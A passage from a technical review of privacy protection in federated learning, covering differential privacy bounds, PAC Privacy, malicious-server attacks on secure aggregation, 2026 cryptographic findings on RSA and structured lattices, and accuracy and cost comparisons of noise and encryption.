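for every $\alpha$ between 1 and $D\Lambda/C^2$. Here $\varepsilon_\alpha$ limits the Rényi divergence, and adding $\ln(1/\delta)/(\alpha-1)$ converts it to the usual $\varepsilon$. The second term in the brackets arises because changing a record also changes the shape of the blur, which can itself give the record away.

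Suppose 100 clients have 1,000 records each, with $C = 1$, $B = 32$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$. If each client contributes 0.01 to $\Lambda$, the best choice of $\alpha$ gives $\varepsilon \approx 0.07$ per round, which is strong protection. If each contributes 0.0001, $\varepsilon$ is about 2.4. If each contributes 0.000001, $\Lambda$ is too small for any permitted $\alpha$, and the theorem gives no guarantee.

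Large models always fall into this last case. If gradients have length at most 1, a client's eigenvalues, scaled in the same way, add up to at most 1, so in a model with a million parameters the smallest is at most one millionth. Usually it is exactly zero, because a client with 1,000 records has gradients in at most 1,000 independent directions. Google's Spanish keyboard model has 1.3 million parameters, so each phone would need at least 1.3 million records to meet the theorem's assumption.

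Zhang and colleagues also prove a version for gradients that all lie in a smaller space. This is more realistic, since gradients in large networks tend to concentrate in a few directions as training proceeds. But the space must contain the gradient of every record a client might hold. Checking this would require collecting the individual gradients, which secure aggregation is meant to prevent.

### Adding noise only where it is missing

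If some directions already vary enough, clients could add noise only in the others. Suppose the two-parameter model needs a variance of at least 25 in every direction. The first parameter already has a variance of 100, so clients need to add 25 only to the second, whereas ordinary noise would add 25 to both.

In the method Zhang and colleagues call water-filling, each client computes the covariance matrix of its own update, finds the directions whose variance is below a chosen minimum, and adds just enough Gaussian noise to raise the variance to that minimum. Clients must still use the bell-curve weights, because water-filling gives no DP guarantee with ordinary batches. The computation needed to find the directions grows with the cube of the number of parameters, although clients can reduce it by treating the parameters in separate blocks.

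Zhang and colleagues don't report how much noise was saved, but they compared the accuracy of three methods at the same level of privacy. Fifty clients trained a linear model and a small image network on handwritten digits. Water-filling was clearly more accurate than ordinary batches with noise in every direction. Both were less accurate than a third method with no sampling randomness, in which clients used all their records with equal weights and added ordinary noise.

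Random weights disturb training just as added noise does, so water-filling may save little noise overall. Another difficulty is that clipping limits how far other clients' updates can vary, whereas Gaussian noise is unbounded, so natural variation may not reduce the amount of Gaussian noise that DP requires. Zhang and colleagues suggest trying bounded noise distributions instead.

How much random batches improve privacy is partly unsettled, even when training includes added noise. *Differential privacy guarantees of Markov chain Monte Carlo algorithms* (2025) cites earlier work suggesting that stronger privacy guarantees could be proved by accounting more fully for this randomness. But in one of the settings the paper studies, how batch size and dataset size affect the guarantee is still an open problem.

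### PAC Privacy

A guarantee might need less noise if it did not have to cover every possible dataset. By 2011, researchers had proposed counting uncertainty about the data as protection, an approach called "noiseless privacy", but they could prove bounds only for a few computations under specific assumptions. *PAC Privacy* (Xiao and Devadas, 2023) replaces such proofs with simulation. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", a term from learning theory.

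In PAC Privacy's definition, someone draws a dataset at random, runs a computation on it and publishes the result. The attacker knows the distribution of possible datasets and has unlimited computing power. PAC Privacy limits the attacker's probability of achieving a stated aim, such as reconstructing a record within a certain error or guessing whether a person is in the dataset. DP's guarantee, by contrast, does not depend on how the data arose.

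Let $p_0$ be the attacker's best chance of success before seeing the result, and $p$ its chance afterwards. Xiao and Devadas prove that for every aim

$$p\ln\frac{p}{p_0} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-p_0} \;\le\; I(X; M(X))$$

The right-hand side is the mutual information between the dataset $X$ and the published result $M(X)$, measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). If a person has an even chance of being in the dataset, an attacker can correctly guess whether they are in it at most 84 percent of the time when the mutual information is 1/4 nat, and at most 56 percent of the time when it is 1/128 nat.

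The data holder finds the necessary noise by running the whole computation on many random datasets, often random halves of a fixed pool, so nobody has to work out the effect of the worst possible record. Results that vary more across these datasets depend more on which records were drawn, so they need more noise. If $\lambda_j$ are the variances of the results along independent directions, Gaussian noise with an average squared length of $(\sum_j \sqrt{\lambda_j})^2$ keeps the mutual information below half a nat.

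In the two-parameter model, PAC Privacy adds no noise to the second parameter if no possible dataset changes it. DP requires noise if any conceivable record could change that parameter, even if no such record exists.

This calculation can still lead to more noise than necessary. *Breaking the Gaussian Barrier* (Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2025) shows that the calculation overestimates the leakage, and so leaves part of the budget unused, unless the noisy result follows a bell curve.

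### Comparing the noise fairly

Xiao and Devadas tested the method on the average of about 30,000 photographs, drawn at random from the 60,000 in CIFAR-10. Noise with an average length of 0.28 kept the mutual information below 1 nat. To guarantee the same limit for any data, a DP method needed noise of length 17.7, or 63 times as long.

However, a limit of 1 nat on the whole dataset guarantees little privacy for a particular photograph. Whether the photograph is in the dataset amounts to at most 0.69 nats of information, so an attacker could learn this with certainty without exceeding the limit. With DP noise of length 17.7, even an observer who knew all the other photographs would guess correctly at most 50.1 percent of the time. If 76 percent were acceptable, DP noise of length 0.07 would be enough, which is less than PAC Privacy added.

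The PAC guarantee's 1-nat limit also covers what an attacker can learn about the dataset as a whole, while the weaker DP guarantee allows much more. Because the draws were independent, the average photograph accounts for at most 1/60,000 of a nat. But as with Elkordy and colleagues' measurements, an unusual record could account for a large share of the total.

The same caution applies to their test with a small neural network for handwritten digits. Adding enough noise to meet a limit of 1 nat reduced the network's accuracy only from 94.8 to 93.5 percent.

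### When PAC Privacy needs no noise

A result that depends only on the general population, and not on the particular records drawn from it, reveals nothing about those records and needs no noise. The randomness in other people's data can also hide one person's contribution well enough without added noise. Suppose each of $n$ people contributes $d$ numbers from the same bell curve, and the aim is to protect each person individually. Xiao and Devadas show that the average needs no added noise if the budget is at least $d/(n-1)$ nats.

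With 10 numbers from each of 1,001 people, this is 0.01 nats, which limits an attacker who starts from even odds to about a 57 percent chance of guessing correctly. With 1.3 million model parameters and 6,500 clients, it is 200 nats, far too much to protect anyone. The simulation method cannot yet take advantage of cases like the first, because its proof requires some noise.

Federated learning makes the simulations harder because no single party holds all the data. Xiao and Devadas propose that clients run them inside a cryptographic protocol that reveals only the final noisy result. The clients would have to repeat the training many times within this protocol, and the proof assumes that they follow it. Xiao and Devadas call finding an efficient way to do this a key challenge.

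### PAC Privacy in training

Training publishes a new model after every step, and each model depends on the previous ones, so PAC limits on single steps do not by themselves limit the total leakage. *Private Prediction via PAC Privacy* (Zhu, Sridhar and Devadas, 2026) solves this by tracking what an ideal attacker would believe after each release and using that to set the noise for the next one. The total budget is then the sum of the budgets for each release.

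Zhu and colleagues used this method to protect a model's predictions instead of its weights. On CIFAR-10, the noisy predictions were 87.79 percent accurate, and an attacker who saw one million of them could guess whether a person's data was used in training with at most 51.08 percent success. Clients in ordinary federated learning need the weights, so this does not protect their training rounds. Zhu and colleagues also used 210,000 private predictions to label public images and trained a second model on those images. They could publish this model, which was 91.86 percent accurate and limited an attacker's success to at most 50.49 percent.

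*PACZero* (Ertan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) extends PAC Privacy to fine-tuning language models. The method forms 128 overlapping subsets from a pool of 1,000 records, with each record in half of them, and secretly chooses one subset as the training set. Each step picks a random direction for changing the model's weights, then tests whether moving forwards or backwards along it reduces the error on each subset. If the result is the same for all 128 subsets, publishing it reveals nothing about which subset was chosen. This happened in 13 to 74 percent of steps, depending on the model and task.

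When the subsets disagree, the method publishes a noisy answer or, in the strictest version, the majority's answer. This strictest version reveals no information about the secret choice. In 16 tests on models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, it stayed within 2 percentage points of the same kind of non-private training. On film-review sentiment, the smallest model reached 90.1 percent, while the best DP run with $\varepsilon$ of 1 or less reached 86.9. With a larger model and $\varepsilon = 2$, DP did better, at 93.8 percent against 91.6.

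The zero-information guarantee covers only the secret choice. The majority's answer reveals nothing about that choice because it depends on all 1,000 records regardless of the choice. Ordinary training on the whole pool would also reveal nothing about a choice it never used. Ertan and colleagues say their guarantee does not cover what the model reveals about the pool, which is the main concern for a patient whose record is in the pool.

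Publishing only one bit per step gives the pool some protection. A run of 1,000 steps reveals at most 1,000 bits, too few to contain the full text of 1,000 records. But a single bit could still reveal that a particular person is in the pool.

Other work has extended the framework. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) applies it to text generation and adds less noise when an ensemble of models agrees. *PAC to the Future* (2026) combines the framework with zero-knowledge proofs, which can show, without revealing the data, that an operator followed the procedure. Its examples include training simple classification and clustering models. None of these systems trains a model across separate clients.

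### Relying on what the data are like

Ertan and colleagues acknowledge that DP is the stronger guarantee, because it holds for every dataset. A guarantee that depends on the data can need less noise, and it is reasonable when someone can verify its assumptions. For example, a company that trains on a random half of its own records knows the distribution exactly, because it made the random choice itself.

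A hospital in a federation is in a weaker position because it would depend on variation in other hospitals' updates, which it cannot see under secure aggregation. It therefore cannot tell whether those updates vary in the direction where its own rare cases stand out, and the protocol includes no warning if they don't.

The choice of distribution also affects who is protected. Suppose a patient's record appears in only one of every thousand possible datasets. Learning whether the record is present then gives less than 0.01 nats of information on average, because it is almost always absent. A PAC budget of 0.01 nats therefore allows a result that reveals the patient's presence every time the record is there. DP's guarantee does not depend on how rarely a patient's record appears.

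## Do the assumptions behind the proofs hold?

Cryptographic guarantees, like those that depend on the data, can fail without warning. A secure-aggregation proof applies only if the server and clients behave as assumed and nobody can solve certain mathematical problems. Some systems also require that secrets held in a processor stay protected. Several of these assumptions looked weaker at the end of 2026 than a year earlier.

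### A server that alters the model

A malicious server, unlike an honest-but-curious one, can manipulate the model it sends clients to train. In an attack by Pasquini and colleagues, the server sent different versions of the model to different clients in the same round. It could then recover individual updates perfectly from the sum, however many clients took part, and match each one to its client.

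*LOKI* (Zhao, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) did this on a larger scale. In one test, 100 clients with 64 small photographs each took part in a single round of federated averaging with secure aggregation. The server recovered 5,290 of the 6,400 photographs, or 83 percent, and matched them to their owners. Across three image collections, the attack recovered 76 to 86 percent of the images, while earlier attacks recovered less than 1 percent.

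Neither attack breaks the masks. The server receives the correct sum and nothing else, as Bonawitz and colleagues proved, but the clients computed their updates from models that the server had tampered with. In the hospital example, the protocol would still add the three counts correctly, but the hospitals would not all be answering the same question. The survey *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) attributes the problem to incorrect use of secure aggregation and to clients that do not check the model they receive.

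A server can also isolate one client's update by filling the group with fake clients. If it controls 999 of 1,000 clients, it can subtract their updates from the sum and read the last one. The 2017 theorem applies only if the number of clients colluding with the server stays within a limit. Protocols usually rely on a directory that lists a public key for every genuine client, but this helps only if someone other than the server decides who is genuine.

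Differential privacy (DP) limits both kinds of attack if the clients apply it themselves. In distributed DP, each client clips its update and adds its share of the noise before masking, so one client's update can't change the sum by more than the clipping limit, even if the server sends an altered model. The privacy budget then holds whatever model the server sends, as long as enough honest clients add noise. If the server is responsible for adding the noise, it can leave it out when it is malicious.

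### Checking what the server does

The survey recommends that clients verify that they all received the same model, which they could do by comparing short digital fingerprints. This would expose both attacks above, because they depend on clients receiving different versions. It would not expose a harmful model sent to every client, because the fingerprints would match. Zhao and colleagues describe an older attack of this kind, Robbing the Fed, which works on summed updates if clients take only one gradient step. The altered model often has to be very large, so clients might notice its size.

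Verifiable aggregation lets outsiders check that the server combined the updates correctly. Clients first publish commitments, which work like sealed envelopes. To commit to a number $m$, a client draws a random number $o$ and publishes

$$c = m \cdot G + o \cdot H$$

where $G$ and $H$ are fixed public elements of a mathematical group. Nobody can work out $m$ from $c$, and the client cannot later pretend that it had committed to a different number. Suppose one client commits to 2 with $o = 5$ and another to 3 with $o = 4$. Anyone can add the two commitments to get $5G + 9H$. The server can then prove that the total is 5 by revealing 5 and 9, without revealing 2 or 3. If it claimed a total of 6, it could not find a second number to match.

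In *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning*, Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues (2026) verify how the server filters updates as well as how it combines them. The server measures how closely each update's direction matches that of the sum of all updates, drops those below a threshold, and averages the rest. It then publishes zero-knowledge proofs that it followed these steps. The proofs don't reveal any individual update or how many updates the server dropped. Generating and checking them took minutes at the scale tested.

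However, the server in this system reads every update. Lesaignoux and colleagues leave out secure aggregation because filtering requires comparisons, which are slow to compute on hidden values. Their clients can detect a server that falsifies the model, but have no protection from one that follows the protocol and inspects their updates. Earlier systems such as VerifyNet combine masks with a check on the result, but only for ordinary sums.

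In Google's newer keyboard training, a program in a trusted execution environment (TEE) does the training instead of the phones, so Google has no opportunity to send the phones altered models. The public log of permitted programs also prevents Google from showing auditors one program and secretly using another on a particular person's data, but only if the hardware is reliable.

### Clients that lie

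Masks hide a malicious client's update as well as an honest one's. A client could send a malformed message that ruins the total, or a well-formed message with false numbers in it.

*Armadillo* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2025) prevents the first and limits the second. Each client proves, without revealing its update, that it followed the protocol and that the update's length and largest entry are within set limits. The server excludes clients whose proofs fail and still completes the sum. If the three hospitals agreed on a maximum count of 50, West could report 50 instead of 23 and raise the total from 42 to 69, but it could not report a million. Distributed DP also requires clients to limit their updates, but without such proofs the server has to trust them to do it.

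Armadillo needs three exchanges between the server and the clients, however many clients take part. ACORN-robust, the best earlier protocol with the same protection, needs more than ten for 1,000 clients, and Armadillo computed a sum up to seven times faster than ACORN-robust. In return, corrupt and absent clients must together make up less than a third of the group, and the same limit applies to members of the committee that helps with decryption.

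Armadillo's privacy proof also assumes an honest-but-curious server. Ma and colleagues argue that ACORN and RoFL, two earlier systems that claimed to withstand a malicious server, lack a valid proof of this when clients must also prove that their inputs are valid. In the usual security proof, the simulator chooses some outputs of a hash function after the fact, so that its fake messages fit the sum. But the clients' proofs involve those outputs too, so the simulator can no longer change them. This is a gap in the proofs and not an attack, but it means that a federation that trusts neither its server nor its clients has less proven protection than earlier papers claimed.

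Limiting the size of updates does not stop a client from sending a misleading update of normal size. The filter by Lesaignoux and colleagues, designed for groups in which up to half of the clients are malicious, can catch some of these. In tests against several kinds of sabotage, the model lost less than 4 percent accuracy on average. But an honest hospital with unusual patients may also send an update that points in an unusual direction, and this kind of filter could exclude it.

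### Which problem an attacker would have to solve

Encryption and short mask seeds are secure only if certain problems are hard. The table matches the main schemes to their problems.

| Scheme | Problem that must stay hard | Threat from a large quantum computer |
|---|---|---|
| Paillier | factoring a product of two large primes | would break it |
| 2017 masking protocol | Diffie–Hellman | would break it |
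| Willow, BFV and CKKS | lattice problems | new attack, not practical so far |
| Armadillo's encryption of updates | lattice problems without special structure | no efficient attack known |

No quantum computer is yet large enough for such attacks, but an observer can store encrypted messages until one is.

Factoring has become easier even without quantum computers. In *RSA-896* (2026), Stephen Weis, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, reports factoring an 896-bit number on 19 September 2026 with the help of the company's model Claude. This was the second record in 16 days, according to *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026). The computation ran on idle graphics processors. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) puts it at ten days and about 30 processor-years, which implies roughly 1,100 processors.

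These records are for RSA, but a Paillier key is also a product of two secret primes, so the same methods apply. The usual method for numbers of this size is the number field sieve. By its standard formula, factoring a 1,024-bit number takes about 30 times as much work as factoring an 896-bit one, so the same processors would need about ten months. In November, Google DeepMind's AI agents found a cheaper way to factor 1,024-bit keys, as Kovacs reports in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (2026).

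1,024-bit Paillier keys are therefore too short for sensitive data. In a federation, a single key can protect every client's updates from every round, so breaking it may be worth the effort. Switching to a longer key does not protect messages that someone has already recorded. By the same formula, a 2,048-bit number takes about a billion times as much work to factor as a 1,024-bit one, and Kovacs reports that keys of this size or larger remain secure against the new method. The 3,072-bit keys that designers commonly choose for Paillier are even harder to factor.

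### How lattice encryption hides a number

BFV, CKKS and similar schemes rely on a problem called learning with errors (LWE) or, more often, on its faster variant Ring-LWE, as Kirshanova, Marcolla and Rovira note. Armadillo uses the original problem in an encryption scheme by Oded Regev. To encrypt a list of numbers $\mathbf{x}$ with a secret key $\mathbf{s}$, a client computes

$$\mathbf{c} = \mathbf{A}\mathbf{s} + \mathbf{e} + \Delta \cdot \mathbf{x}$$

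in wrap-around arithmetic. $\mathbf{A}$ is a public table of random numbers, $\mathbf{e}$ is a list of small random errors, and $\Delta$ scales the message up so that the errors cannot damage it.

Suppose the numbers wrap around at 1,000 and $\Delta$ is 100. For one entry, $\mathbf{A}\mathbf{s}$ is 437, the error is 3 and the message is 4, so the client sends 437 + 3 + 400 = 840. Someone with the key subtracts 437 to get 403, rounds it to 400 and divides by $\Delta$ to recover 4. The LWE assumption is that nobody can efficiently tell the masked values from random numbers when the errors are present.

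A table for a key of 1,024 numbers can contain more than a million random entries. Ring-LWE saves space by generating a square table from a single row. Each later row is the one above it shifted by one place, with the sign flipped on the number that wraps around. The first row's 1,024 numbers therefore describe the whole table, and computers can multiply by it much faster. Module-LWE, an intermediate version, builds a table from several such blocks.

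Such regular tables might give an attacker something to exploit. In *Now It Can Be Told* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalls that he had long asked why standards bodies did not accept larger keys in exchange for less structure.

### The attack on structured lattices

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattices, reporting results that an internal version of Claude had found. One describes a quantum attack that exploits the regular structure. The other three support the security of lattice encryption, according to Martin (2026) in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*.

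A new panel of cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, explains the attack in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). For blocks with $n$ rows and a rank $k$, which measures how many blocks the scheme combines, the running time is about

$$n^{\,\mathrm{poly}(k)\,\log n}$$

where $\mathrm{poly}(k)$ stands for some polynomial in $k$. If $k$ stays fixed, this grows much more slowly with $n$ than the exponential time that cryptographers expected. For comparison, when $n$ rises from 256 to 1,024, $2^n$ rises from $2^{256}$ to $2^{1024}$, while $n^{\log_2 n}$ rises only from $2^{64}$ to $2^{100}$.

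These figures show only the rate of growth, because the formula leaves out enormous factors. CIRG estimates that attacking even the weakest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two post-quantum standards from the US standards institute NIST, would take far more than $2^{1000}$ quantum operations. Older attacks need vastly fewer operations and are still far from practical. The new attack gains on them as $n$ grows, but both standards keep $n$ at 256 and increase $k$ for more security. Hoffman-Andrews and Portnoy (2026), in *What This Week's Cryptography News Means for You*, conclude that the new attack would make a difference only at impractically large key sizes.

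BFV and CKKS use polynomials with thousands of coefficients, so their $n$ is larger than in these standards and CIRG's estimate does not carry over to them directly. The larger $n$ does not show that the attack is practical against them, and the attack would still need a large quantum computer. But operators who expect encrypted updates to stay secret for decades need a separate estimate for the sizes they use.

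Experts differed on how much the result matters. Before the paper came out, Aaronson wrote that Ring-LWE and Module-LWE could no longer count as hard for quantum computers. In a later update, quoted in Tsai's *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (2026), Aaronson added that the effect on encryption might depend strongly on whether someone can reduce the extra computation that a larger rank requires. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, advises people who already use the standards to do nothing for now, because a rushed change could introduce mistakes. CIRG expects improvements to the attack soon, but does not know whether they will make real systems easier to break.

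Anthropic found no better quantum attack on lattices without special structure, and some of its other results strengthen the case for these lattices. Both findings favour Armadillo's encryption, but Armadillo's clients also exchange messages under ordinary public-key encryption, which could fail separately.

CIRG also mentions separate attacks on structured lattices that run on conventional computers in slightly less than exponential time. The attacks build on OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. InstaHide's worst-case argument therefore relied on a premise now known to be false.

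### The weaknesses that nobody has named

A separate discovery affects cryptography already in use on the internet. On 2 December, the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of national security systems to adopt post-quantum cryptography faster. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) linked the advisory to the lattice papers, but the advisory and the papers are unrelated.

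Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement on 5 December that researchers at each company had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some current cryptography while testing unreleased models. The companies say the weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and pose no immediate threat to the public. They have not named the affected algorithms or published their methods.

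*NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reports that Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, had been briefed and advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves is affected. The two companies have not confirmed that these systems are affected. Without the names of the algorithms, outsiders cannot tell which federated protocols, if any, the discovery weakens.

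Operators can still prepare. The pairwise masks of the 2017 protocol do not have to come from Diffie–Hellman, so a post-quantum method of agreeing on seeds could replace it. CIRG recommends combining schemes that rely on different mathematics, and building systems so that operators can replace any of them quickly. Such combinations, in which an attacker has to break both schemes, are already common on the web. According to Martin, about 70 percent of browser traffic to Cloudflare uses ML-KEM, typically together with an older algorithm.

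These changes protect only future messages. A server that kept the traffic from an old round could unmask the individual updates if someone later broke the key agreement. Noise in a published model would still protect people from anyone who sees only the model, because that protection does not depend on a problem being hard to compute. Under distributed DP, though, each unmasked update would contain only its own small share of the noise.

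### Hardware that leaks

A TEE keeps the machine's operator from reading a program's memory directly, but the operator may still learn something from side effects, such as how long a step takes or which parts of memory the program uses. Gascón and Raykova wrote in May 2026 that researchers regularly find such side channels, citing SNPeek and TDXray as examples. Some break the TEE's own protection, while others expose a particular program running inside it. Manufacturers can fix the known ones, but Gascón and Raykova expect researchers to find more.

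They therefore argue for adding cryptography inside the hardware protection, as their SafetyCore system does. An attacker who gets past the hardware would still have to break the lattice encryption or corrupt enough members of the committee that helps decrypt the total.

Some protections still depend on the hardware alone. If an attack lets the operator falsify the hardware's report of which program is running, outsiders can no longer check that the server runs the published code, even though the contributions stay encrypted. Google's keyboard training cannot add the encryption layer because its program has to read the examples, so a side channel could expose what people typed.

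### Software that has to match the privacy proof

DP does not rely on a computational problem being hard to solve, but its guarantee holds only if the software does what the proof assumes. For example, the total $\varepsilon$ of about 1.26 that Abadi and colleagues proved for 10,000 steps at $\sigma = 4$ holds only if every step uses a new random 1 percent of the records and the choice stays secret.

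Suppose the software instead goes through the records in a fixed order that an observer knows. Each record still takes part in 100 steps, but the observer now knows which ones. In the zCDP variant the total is

$$\rho = \frac{100}{2 \cdot 4^2} = 3.125$$

which converts to an $\varepsilon$ of about 15 at the same $\delta = 10^{-5}$. The noise is the same and the model would probably be just as accurate, so nothing in the results would reveal the mistake. DP-FTRL avoids this risk because its proof doesn't need random sampling.

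The noise must also be unpredictable. An unsuitable random number generator, like the one in the InstaHide challenge, could let an observer work out the noise and subtract it.

Even specialists make errors in privacy accounting, as in the first version of the DP-FTRL paper. Public code lets outsiders check whether the sampling, clipping and noise match what the proof requires. They need to do this before the model is released, because the operator cannot add noise to copies that other people already have.

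## What noise costs in accuracy and encryption costs in computation

Even when the protection works as proved, noise mainly makes the model less accurate, while encryption leaves the model almost unchanged but adds computing time, network traffic and coordination. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 test both methods on the same task, which helps in comparing these drawbacks, but their figures need careful reading.

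### Two comparisons on images

In *A Selective Homomorphic Encryption Approach for Faster Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning*, Korkmaz and Rao (2025) compare homomorphic encryption, differential privacy (DP) and FAS, their own mixture of the two. FAS encrypts a fixed share of the weights, adds noise to the rest and scrambles their bits with a key. Ten clients trained four image models for ten rounds, using CIFAR-10 photographs and four medical collections. The table shows some of the training times in minutes.

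| Model and images | Everything encrypted | FAS |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 530 | 68 |
| ResNet-50, kidney scans | 861 | 399 |
| MobileNetV2, kidney scans | 163 | 100 |
| MobileNetV2, chest X-rays | 610 | 555 |
| EfficientNetB0, retinal images | 1,298 | 1,351 |

FAS saved 87 percent of the time in the first row but was slower in the last. Korkmaz and Rao report savings of up to 90 percent, but their example compares 52 minutes on kidney scans with 610 minutes on chest X-rays. The 52 minutes are also hard to reconcile with the 100 minutes they report elsewhere for the same model and scans.

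In the set of timings with the shorter figure, FAS added 13 to 27 percent to the time of unprotected training on the kidney scans, MaskCrypt added 32 to 59 percent, and FedML-HE added 38 to 77 percent. Korkmaz and Rao reconstructed the times for the other two methods from the published descriptions. FAS is faster because it picks the weights to encrypt without measuring which ones are sensitive, but this also weakens its protection. With 10 percent of the weights encrypted, reconstructed images scored 58 percent on a similarity measure where lower means better protection, compared with 55 percent for MaskCrypt and 52 percent for FedML-HE.

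Korkmaz and Rao report neither a privacy budget nor the accuracy of a model trained with DP alone, so we can learn little from their study about how much accuracy is lost to noise. Their theorem adds up a separate budget for every readable weight, as Jin and colleagues' does, so for a large model the total soon becomes too big to guarantee much privacy. The scrambling doesn't protect the weights from a curious server either, because the server holds the key and unscrambles them before averaging.

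*SelectiveShield* (Li, Yan and Liu, 2025) does state a budget, $\varepsilon = 1$. Li, Yan and Liu trained small networks for ten rounds with 20 clients, dividing the data unevenly between them. They compared two DP methods, one that protects a whole client and one that protects a single record. The table gives the percentage of test images classified correctly. Fashion-MNIST contains pictures of clothing, and SVHN contains photographed house numbers.

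| Images | FedML-HE | MaskCrypt | DP for a client | DP for a record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.2 | 98.1 | 98.2 | 98.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 88.9 | 88.7 | 88.4 | 87.2 |
| SVHN | 87.7 | 86.7 | 87.3 | 84.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 57.1 | 56.6 | 53.8 | 49.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 27.0 | 32.9 | 24.5 | 30.8 |

Noise appears to reduce accuracy very little on easy images and by a few points on harder ones, but most of these differences are too small to attribute to noise with confidence. FedML-HE and MaskCrypt both leave the average update practically unchanged, so their models should be equally accurate. On CIFAR-100, however, they differ by 5.9 points, which is more than most of the gaps between encryption and noise.

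The results for protecting a whole client are also too good for the stated budget. If all 20 clients take part in all ten rounds and $\delta$ is $10^{-5}$, the zCDP rule requires noise of about 15 clipping limits in every entry of the sum. The CIFAR-10 network has about a million weights, so the noise vector would be roughly 16,000 clipping limits long, while the sum of 20 clipped updates is at most 20 clipping limits long. No network could learn much from such a noisy sum. The budget therefore probably covers something narrower than a client's whole participation, perhaps a single round.

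### Heart disease in four Swedish counties

In *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Differential Privacy and Homomorphic Encryption*, Sharma, Pajula and colleagues (2026) used health records of 660,427 people to predict who would have a heart attack or heart failure within four years. They divided the records among four clients, one per county. The clients ran on separately managed machines, connected partly over the public internet, and trained a logistic regression with 11 parameters and a neural network with 66.

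The AUC in the table is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a random person who falls ill than to a random person who doesn't. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. "Found" is the share of future patients whom the model flagged.

| Training | Network: AUC | Network: found | Regression: AUC | Regression: found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled data | 0.672 | 16.6% | 0.670 | 20.5% |
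| Federated, unprotected | 0.680 | 18.4% | 0.663 | 20.4% |
| Federated, CKKS encryption | 0.686 | 19.0% | 0.664 | 20.5% |
| Federated, DP | 0.657 | 7.9% | 0.623 | 1.8% |

Encryption did not measurably reduce accuracy. Noise lowered the network's AUC by only 0.023, but at the same rate of false alarms the network identified fewer than half as many future patients, a drop that a hospital would notice. The regression with noise identified almost none of them, but it also raised far fewer false alarms, so a different cut-off would have recovered some of the loss.

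Training the network took 10 hours 29 minutes without protection, 17 hours 25 minutes with noise and 17 hours 42 minutes with encryption. Encrypting and decrypting took only 0.02 seconds per round, or five seconds over 250 rounds, and adding noise to 66 numbers takes negligible time, so most of the extra seven hours must have another cause, such as slower cloud machines on the day. For the regression, all three versions took about 19 minutes.

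An encrypted network update took 5.4 megabytes, while its 66 numbers would fit into 264 bytes unencrypted. The ratio would be much smaller for a large model, because one CKKS ciphertext at these settings can hold 4,096 numbers and most of the slots were empty. For the regression, Sharma and colleagues report updates of 1.8 kilobytes. That figure may be a mistake or refer to unencrypted updates, because even a single encrypted number takes more than 100 kilobytes at the settings they describe.

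They conclude that encryption suits this application better because noise did more damage. That is right for accuracy, but their version of DP needed a lot of noise. Each county clipped its finished update and added noise before sending it, so the noise had to hide the county's entire contribution. Hiding one patient takes far less noise, because in a single gradient step, one of the 68,476 people in the smallest county can shift that county's average by at most 1/68,476 of the clipping limit.

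The two models' privacy budgets also differ too much for the models to be compared. The network used $\varepsilon = 1$ and the regression $\varepsilon = 10{,}000$, apparently in each round. Sharma and colleagues give no total for the 250 rounds, but simple addition would give 250 for the network and 2.5 million for the regression.

### When encryption costs 1,200 percent

How much computation encryption adds depends heavily on how the data are divided. In *Towards End-to-End Privacy-Preserving AI for Real-Time ECG Monitoring*, Yüksel (2026) trained models on 21,799 heart recordings from 18,869 patients, divided among simulated hospitals in four different ways. CKKS encryption protected what the hospitals exchanged from an honest-but-curious server.

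| Who holds what | Accuracy | Added by encryption |
|---|---|---|
| Each hospital has different patients | 97.82% | 30% |
| Each hospital has different measurements of the same patients | 99.91% | 456% |
| Different patients, plus one client with heart recordings for everyone | 98.18% | 58% |
| A similar mixture, where that client is also the server and holds the diagnoses | 97.09% | 1,200% |

An overhead of 1,200 percent means 13 times the original computation. When hospitals have different patients, each can train alone and encrypt one update per round. When they hold different measurements of the same patients, no hospital can compute a prediction alone, so they must also exchange encrypted intermediate results. In federated learning on phones and in most hospital networks, participants hold data on different people, so the relevant overhead is 30 percent.

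Training on pooled data was 98.46 percent accurate, 0.64 points higher than training on data divided by patient. Encryption may not have caused the gap, because splitting the data also changes training, and one of the encrypted arrangements did better than pooling. In *Privacy-preserving AI can protect your heart data, the bill is the problem*, Zorz (2026) expects costs to be higher in real hospitals than in simulated ones because their data and networks are messier.

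*Secure Federated XGBoost with CUDA-accelerated Homomorphic Encryption via NVIDIA FLARE* (2025) found a similar gap for a method that builds decision trees. Even on the dataset where encryption added the most overhead for clients with different records, that overhead was only about 5 percent of the overhead for clients with different measurements. The test ran on a single machine, so the results leave out the overhead of sending the ciphertexts.

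### A language model trained entirely with noise

The clearest evidence of how much noise reduces a large model's accuracy comes from outside federated learning. In *VaultGemma* (2025), Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues at Google trained a one-billion-parameter language model from scratch in a data centre, using DP with a privacy budget of $\varepsilon = 2$ and $\delta = 1.1 \cdot 10^{-10}$. The table compares its test scores with those of two models trained without DP, one recent and one from 2019.

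| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
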